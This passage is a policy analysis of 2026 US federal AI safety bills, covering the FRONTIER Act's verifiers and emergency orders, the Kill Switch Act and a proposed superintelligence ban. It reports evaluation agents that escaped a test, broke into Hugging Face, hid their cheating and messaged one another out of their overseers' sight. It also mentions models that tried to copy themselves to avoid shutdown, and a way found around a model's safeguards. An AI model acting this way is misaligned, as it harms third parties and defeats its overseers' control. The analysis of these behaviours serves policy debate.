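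The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks. This could be a substantial change, because state laws mostly let companies decide how demanding their frameworks are. Large developers would also send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months. They could use a different schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed, whereas California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule on its own.

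Violating these duties would carry fines of up to $1 million for each day of the violation, so a company that failed to publish a framework for a year could owe $365 million. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue for the fines. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the states' suits, so a U.S. attorney general who wanted a mild settlement could sue to keep the states out of the case.

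### Private verifiers

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its framework. The verifier that a very large developer must hire has the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough.

Verifiers would need a federal licence and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

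The bill has verifiers apply a strange test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass, even though few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster from one product. Verifiers would also have to estimate economic benefits, which takes different skills from testing whether a model can help make a pathogen or deceive its monitors.

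The bill requires the company to describe what it will do about a verifier's recommendations, but does not expressly require it to carry them out. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment, which would put some public pressure on it to act.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this the most promising federal proposal so far. He likes the verifiers because they let the law avoid detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation is less confident. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, it argues that a private market for verification does not yet exist and that the government must do the work itself at first.

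The bill's timetable makes this objection more serious. The duty to hire a verifier would begin no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary licensed one with enough capacity. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The sponsors tried to attract verifiers by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take on the work without some protection, but with this much protection, their main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence. The company would also choose and pay its own verifier, so a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one.

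### Emergency orders

H.R. 9925 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company had never released it. S. 2938 and the state laws include no such power.

The process would start with a provisional order. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect at once and last for up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

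To go further, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. Orders would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

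The courts would have a small role. Except on constitutional grounds, a company could not challenge a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the government let the provisional order lapse, the company might never get a court ruling on whether it was lawful, though the Secretary could not simply issue another provisional order on the same facts. A challenge to a final order would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

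Some restriction on the courts makes sense, because a judge's temporary stay could defeat the purpose of an emergency order. But the bill sets a loose standard for using the power. It defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable possibility of harm, a model could present one today even if the harm was years away. A Secretary with a grudge against a company could exploit that wording. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about every order within three days, which is a real check, but would have to publish only final orders.

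The same section would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Which state laws would go

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risk, and of related test results and model details;
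- outside audits and verification of that work, including any licence or certificate a state might require before release;
- reports to the authorities about safety incidents.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act, which would override the core of all three. The word "new" might prompt a lawsuit, since California could argue that its duties predate the federal act, but the summary makes clear that the sponsors intend to override existing state laws.

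States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, so the California attorney general's suit against OpenAI, which relies on the law of deception and public nuisance, could probably continue. States could also regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children from AI systems, and set rules for their own agencies. California's law on training data would probably survive this version, because the bill covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk.

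H.R. 9925 gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The bill also does not list state whistleblower protections among the barred subjects, so those in California and Illinois might remain in force.

The bill might leave room for a stricter kind of state law. A duty to take reasonable care, or a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so a state could try again to pass something like SB 1047. Developers would argue that Congress had impliedly preempted such a law, and a court would have to decide.

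The June draft's limits on states would have expired after three years. The limits in H.R. 9925 cover fewer subjects but have no expiry date. The bill also sets no separate start date for them, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. For up to a year, therefore, California apparently could not enforce its framework rules and the federal ones would not yet apply. The sponsors could easily close this gap by delaying the limits on states until the federal duties began.

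### One national rule or a federal minimum

The bill's sponsors argue that developers need one clear standard instead of a patchwork. For now this is not a strong argument about frontier safety, because the three state laws share their main definitions and apply mostly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to send similar reports to three states.

A better argument is that one large state could later, in effect, set the rules for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there, because developers release the same models everywhere. Two states could also impose conflicting requirements.

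The federal government also knows things that states do not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. That is a good reason to have a federal regulator, but it does not explain why states should have to stop regulating.

Supporters of a federal "floor", a minimum that states may exceed, worry that Congress will set a weak rule and then leave it unchanged. In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.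 They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards, whereas H.R. 9925 leaves much of the judgement to private verifiers.

H.R. 9925 is evidence for the view that states should remain free to experiment. Much of its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, its 72-hour deadline and registration duty resemble New York's, and its compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, those states could not have tried these ideas.

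When it took effect, the bill would still be stronger than the state laws in several respects, including its daily fines, reporting duty and emergency orders. Someone who cared only about safety could reasonably accept limits on state laws in exchange. But the bill's limit on states is permanent, which is harder to defend because AI changes quickly and Congress has yet to pass a general frontier safety law. Restoring the three-year expiry date would give developers a period of uniform rules and force Congress to revisit the subject.

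### Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act

On 19 November, about two weeks after the elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated bill does not preempt stronger state laws. The bill keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the bill.

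The concession on state laws may have looked unnecessary because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. But they would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill. Unless Republicans change their minds about state laws, Democrats may have to offer the concession again.

On the same day as Trahan's summary, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The outline included compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and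 other states to set their own safeguards. The White House had helped to defeat a Utah bill months earlier.

The sponsors followed the outline with draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal stronger than the revised FRONTIER Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

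Developers increasingly use AI to build better AI, and some researchers fear that this could speed up until people cannot keep control. The draft would also let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. There is no agreed measure of how fast a model's abilities grow, so the oversight requirement would be easier to enforce than the limit on growth.

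Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Evaluators need time to recruit staff and write standards, but developers could release several generations of models before the evaluators were ready.

In early December 2026 the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

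## Bills in Congress to shut down dangerous AI or ban superintelligence

Two bills from the second half of 2026 would do more than make developers disclose and audit their precautions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department could supervise it. The first bill has sponsors from both parties and fairly modest aims, although its text needs work. The second has little chance of passing soon, but it raises the larger question of whether the law should forbid some AI systems altogether.

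### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was running on two OpenAI models, one of them not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said it had been measuring models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt advanced attacks.

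More than a thousand agents escaped from the exercise and broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections for future tests.

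No criminal had directed the agents, and they caused trouble without a grand plan, while only trying to complete a test. The incident is therefore good evidence that misalignment can do real damage outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary work, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack.

Legislators had a second recent case in mind. In June, the Commerce Department had put export controls on two leading Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had in effect used an export law to shut down both models. The department lifted the controls later that month.

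### Who would need a kill switch

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The sponsors therefore probably wrote most of the bill before they knew about the incident, which may explain why it fits the incident rather badly.

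The bill covers a company that runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so a company could argue that the bill, read literally, exempts its newest and most capable model. The sponsors presumably meant to count revenue from all of a company's covered models together.

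The Department of Homeland Security could correct this by updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the abilities of the models, and how developers make the weights available. This is more flexible than S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which Congress must approve a new definition, but it also lets a single department decide how many companies the law covers.

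The department would also have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. These could matter if, for example, a power company relied on a model to manage its network, because an abrupt shutdown might cause the sort of harm the law is supposed to prevent.

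The bill does not require a company to prove in advance that its switch works. The department would audit compliance only after it had issued an order and the company had confirmed carrying it out. The rules could add regular drills, and probably should, because an untested switch can't be relied on in an emergency. In 2023, Stuart Russell asked the Senate for a switch that would activate automatically if a system broke into other computers, but under this bill someone would have to notice the problem first.

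### Orders to shut down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count, provided that it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
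- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill defines loss of control as the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are sensible, and include subverting a monitor, gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights, and disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting. But the general definition has no threshold of harm. If a coding agent deleted a test that its program kept failing, so that the program appeared to work, the department could call it a loss of control because nobody intended that goal. The company would then have 15 days to report it. A popular model might produce many such incidents every day.

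The Secretary's response would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn affected users as far as practicable. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

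Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the switch, could cost $2 million a day.

A president who disliked a company could abuse this power by having the department find a trivial incident, announce that it showed loss of control, and suspend the company's main product. The order would have no expiry date, whereas emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act lapse unless the government renews them. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. An order could also require the company to suspend users whom the department considered likely to break the law or the company's terms of service.

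The best reply to this objection is that the government already has improvised powers of this kind, as Anthropic learned in June. A law written for the purpose, which required officials to make a finding and let companies challenge orders in court, could restrain officials better than improvised use of export controls. But the bill would still let the government use export controls, so on its own it would add a power without removing the old one. Three changes would answer most of the objection: a requirement that the incident threaten serious harm, a time limit on orders, and a deadline for telling Congress.

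The bill is too broad in that respect, but it may also be too narrow to cover the events its sponsors used to promote it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the two members say the bill addresses the problems caused by both incidents. But OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, and the bill's definitions of a covered incident and loss of control both exclude structured testing. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on their assignment, which was why they broke into Hugging Face. A better exclusion would apply only while a system stayed inside the developer's own test environment.

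The Anthropic case is also a poor fit because the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident, and a way around a model's safeguards creates only a risk that somebody will misuse the model.

### Copies that no switch can reach

A developer can use a kill switch only on computers it controls, so it cannot shut down other people's copies of a model after publishing the weights. Scott Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 for this reason.

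The Kill Switch Act has a similar effect through its definition of a covered company. A developer that only offers its weights for download, and does not run the model for customers, would not be covered. A large cloud company that ran somebody else's open model as a service might be, if it earned enough from the service, so the government could probably stop some of the biggest hosts from running a dangerous open model. It could not stop private users, small hosts or foreign hosts. The department would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updated the definitions, but a new definition would not remove the copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

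Lieu seems to have mainly models whose weights companies keep private in mind. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he attributes the recent unauthorised hacks to "advanced closed-weight models". A kill switch is worth having for these models, and it may be enough for years if the most capable models remain closed.

The company's shutdown switch would not stop a copy of a model running elsewhere, whether someone stole the model or it copied itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, supported the bill partly because advanced models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. The bill would work best if people caught such a system early, when it first gets access to its own weights, and a report that arrives 15 days later could be far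 too late.

### Lieu's timetable

Lieu said on 6 August that Congress had to pass the bill this year. The bill has broad support from AI safety groups. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared it to the brakes that let cars go fast, an argument aimed at people who worry about slowing American companies down. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called it a step in the right direction but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. Lieu and Moran cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, though few people have an obvious reason to oppose that in a poll.

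The bill had not become law by early December. If it expires with this Congress, Lieu can reintroduce it in a House that his party controls. He could also rewrite it to address what happened at Hugging Face.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. They thought an off switch was not enough. Sanders told the Associated Press that people should not develop something smarter than themselves that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

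Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion depends on what a system could do, so a model might meet it without having any tendency to attack anyone.

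The first test became slightly narrower during September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, had proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI as well. It also included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, because a company could build a forbidden system before anyone realised what it was. The sponsors therefore added a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify the system's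 own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Internal use would also be illegal, so the bill avoids the large gap in S. 2938.

The bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause would probably affect most of the leading developers but leave much ordinary AI alone. The staffing condition is risky because the pause could become indefinite without a vote to make it so, if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders or Congress refused to fund it.

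After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This resembles the licensing system that Sam Altman recommended in 2023 and that Hawley and Blumenthal later left out of their testing bill. A board of experts would advise the department. The department's staff would monitor frontier systems throughout development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the staff would supervise its destruction.

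People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

### The argument for a ban

The sponsors have not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but the case for a permanent ban seems to need six claims:

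1. Companies could build superintelligence soon enough that Congress should act now.
2. People might lose control of it, with catastrophic results.
3. The law can identify forbidden systems before they become too dangerous to stop.
4. The government can enforce the ban in the United States.
5. An American ban would make the world safer even though China is also developing AI.
6. The danger avoided is worth more than the benefits lost.

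The case for acting soon has become stronger since the bill's introduction. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. The estimate does not establish when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. Gary Marcus, who testified to the Senate in 2023, complains that the bill focuses too much on hypothetical risks at the expense of current ones. He still favours a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). His complaint about priorities is fair, but it is a weak reason to wait, because a disaster might be irreversible and Congress can only prevent it while it is still hypothetical.

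Nobody has shown that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, is less definite and says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". People can support the ban without Scholz's confidence, because even a fairly small chance that a product might kill everyone would normally be enough to keep it off the market. It is also hard to be sure that the chance is small when developers cannot reliably control the much weaker agents they have now. OpenAI did stop its agents, though, which an optimist could take as a sign that companies will learn from smaller failures before they build anything uncontrollable.

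#### Can the law say what it forbids?

The definition is the weakest part of the bill. Applying "most domains or tasks" requires a list of tasks, and the result may depend on who writes it. Marcus calls the proposal naive about the difficulty of benchmarking and fears that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. Developers would also have a reason to choose tests that their models fail. The other half of the definition is no easier to apply. No safe experiment can measure whether a system could destroy humanity, and its chances of doing so would depend partly on the money, computers and people it could use.

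The precursor traits are easier to observe, but they cover too many models. A model that can play a bluffing game can deceive people, at least in a sense. More seriously, the sponsors said in their press release that current models could already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing products, and that looks right if the sponsors' description of those products is accurate. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would spare smaller and simpler ones, but his statement does not answer Reason's point about the systems that the public uses most.

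The plan to remove dangerous abilities under supervision suggests that the sponsors expected companies to alter existing models, not delete them. Removing such abilities would be difficult because the knowledge a model needs to repair a security flaw is usually enough to exploit one.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's rule would allow narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Developers could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating to a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they could align and control those systems. Legislators would not have to define superintelligence exactly, because the developer would bear the burden of proof at every step beyond the frontier. The authority would still have to decide what counts as high assurance, and a weak authority might accept too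 little evidence. But the rule is better than a list of forbidden traits, several of which useful models already have.

#### Enforcement at home

A domestic ban is easier to enforce than it may sound, because the largest training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide and which only a few companies can afford. Sanders had already targeted data centres in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he drafted in March. It would have stopped construction of new ones until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI.

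The ban would become harder to enforce if developers learned to produce the same abilities with less computation, because inspectors who looked only at the biggest data centres would miss some of the relevant work. Prison sentences might help enforcement by persuading employees to refuse illegal work or report it. According to Reason, however, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That could deter researchers from legitimate work close to what the ban prohibits, particularly if its limits are unclear.

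#### Competition with China

Donald Trump expressed the main political objection when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Marcus, who wants much more regulation than Trump, also thinks a unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

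How much this objection matters depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, building one first would not be a victory, and a slower American programme would at least remove one way disaster could happen. If control is possible but difficult, being second to a hostile government could be very bad. People on the two sides often talk past each other because they assume different answers.

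Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that leaders could do the same for AI. The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports his bill, because Reagan did not scrap American missiles before the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its own, whereas the bill would start the American pause immediately. A pause might show China that the United States was serious, or it might give away something China would otherwise have had to bargain for. Congress could reduce this problem by having the pause expire on a set date unless China accepted similar limits. Such a deal would need inspections. On the day the bill came out, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

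#### The benefits lost

Casar said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Simpler systems could still produce some of them, but a permanent ban would give up whatever only a superintelligence could do. If a superintelligence could be made safe and would cure common diseases decades sooner, the ban would prevent it from saving an enormous number of lives.

A later Congress could repeal the ban once researchers had solved the problem of control, which reduces the ban's expected harm. But repeal would face the same obstacles that stop most bills, and companies would have less reason to fund research on controlling systems they were never allowed to build. Marcus's conditional rule is better in this respect because a developer could earn permission by proving that its system was safe. Even someone who accepts every claim about the danger should therefore prefer a ban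 that allows exceptions under demanding conditions to one that allows none, unless they think that any authority able to grant permission would eventually grant it too easily.

### Groups that held back

Supporters of AI regulation are split over this bill, which goes further than the Kill Switch Act. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July. In September, he said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that his group wanted "a more measured approach". Other campaigners want bans. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI has said it is working with legislators around the world on prohibitions like the one in a British bill. Pinsent Masons thought the Sanders proposal was unlikely to succeed.

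The bill, S. 5493, was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, Cappelletti reported, although opposition to AI companies does not follow party lines neatly. Sanders has attended an AI conference alongside the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and the two also agree in opposing data centres.

On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then repeats the process. Days later he proposed starting with a "skinny bill" on this subject in the new Congress and said it might win some Republican votes. A narrower bill would be easier to explain, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the first bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, mentions only once and never defines. The definition would have to specify how much AI research people must continue to do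 themselves.

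## The stalled Senate safety talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed that AI companies should slow down, and the Senate's Republican leader was negotiating a bill that could let the government block dangerous models. But the Senate passed no AI safety bill. The negotiators disagreed about how far the law should go and who should test the models, President Trump opposed regulation, and the November election left little time. By 29 September the talks had stopped. That day Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Democrat's rival bill, and AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump.

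### A week of warnings

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The Office of Senator Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at Anthropic, responded that AI had a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity within a decade and that the company had no plan to tackle the problem.

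New evidence also emerged about the summer's incident. Stan (2026) recounts in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki for two months, as well as breaking into Hugging Face. In the week Coxon resigned, six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten other undisclosed sites. This made it harder to treat the Hugging Face break-in as an isolated accident.

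On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they made their models more capable. Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. In 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that strict safety standards might slow development as a side effect, but now he was calling for a slowdown as a goal in itself. The three men run rival companies, and their agreement was not binding. Because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, they had given Congress a good reason to legislate, perhaps without meaning to.

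Congress returned from recess on Monday 14 September. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Bernie Sanders had arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties two days later. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was scheduled to speak.

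John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who worried in 2023 about Congress rushing to regulate AI, was preparing a kill switch bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect his bill, Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, or Hawley's safety bill to advance.

### The case against haste

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress raced into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to meet with leading AI executives and handle AI as they had earlier technologies. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, disagreed and called for a special session.

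Johnson was right that hurried laws are often bad, and some of the bills before Congress had obvious drafting errors. But Congress had been holding hearings on the subject for more than three years, so a vote in September 2026 would not have been very sudden. His point about China is harder to assess. The Senate draft would have applied only to the most advanced models, and the heads of the leading companies had just said they wanted to go more slowly. An opponent could reply that slowing down would benefit China.

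Amodei responded to this objection some weeks later, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He was open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but thought that unlikely. Failing that, he wanted democracies to regulate the pace of their own companies while slowing China down by controlling chip exports, cracking down on distillation and tightening security at AI laboratories. It is uncertain whether this would gain enough time, since that depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American chips and models.

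### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft

Three senators made the most serious attempt at a law: John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader; Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far to go, though the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year.

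The senators had published no text, so this account of the bill relies on Stan's summary of what aides and a lobbyist told Reuters. AI developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The bill would also override state AI laws.

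Courts usually enforce a duty of care only after harm has occurred, but the Senate version might have been enforced earlier. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An official could then have questioned the developer's precautions before a release.

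On paper, the bill was stricter than the state laws it would have displaced. California and New York had both dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and California had also dropped a duty of reasonable care. The bill, backed by two senior Republicans, contained something close to both. It offered supporters of regulation a much better bargain than the 2025 moratorium, which had given them nothing in return. Much would have depended on the wording, though, because a company can design a product "with the goal" of preventing a catastrophe and still design it badly.

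The draft's duty of care might also not have covered the dangers that had caused the alarm. Cruz wrote that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and the final text might have been limited to those. Coxon had warned about self-improving AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's computers without building any weapon.

#### Who runs the tests

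The main argument was over testing. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz favoured a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The choice between government and private testers mattered because the government can't sensibly block a model without evidence that it is dangerous, and the testers would supply that evidence. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons, but an administration that dislikes regulation could tell them not to test thoroughly. Private testers are further from political control, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, as the FRONTIER Act proposed for its verifiers.

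#### What the safety groups wanted

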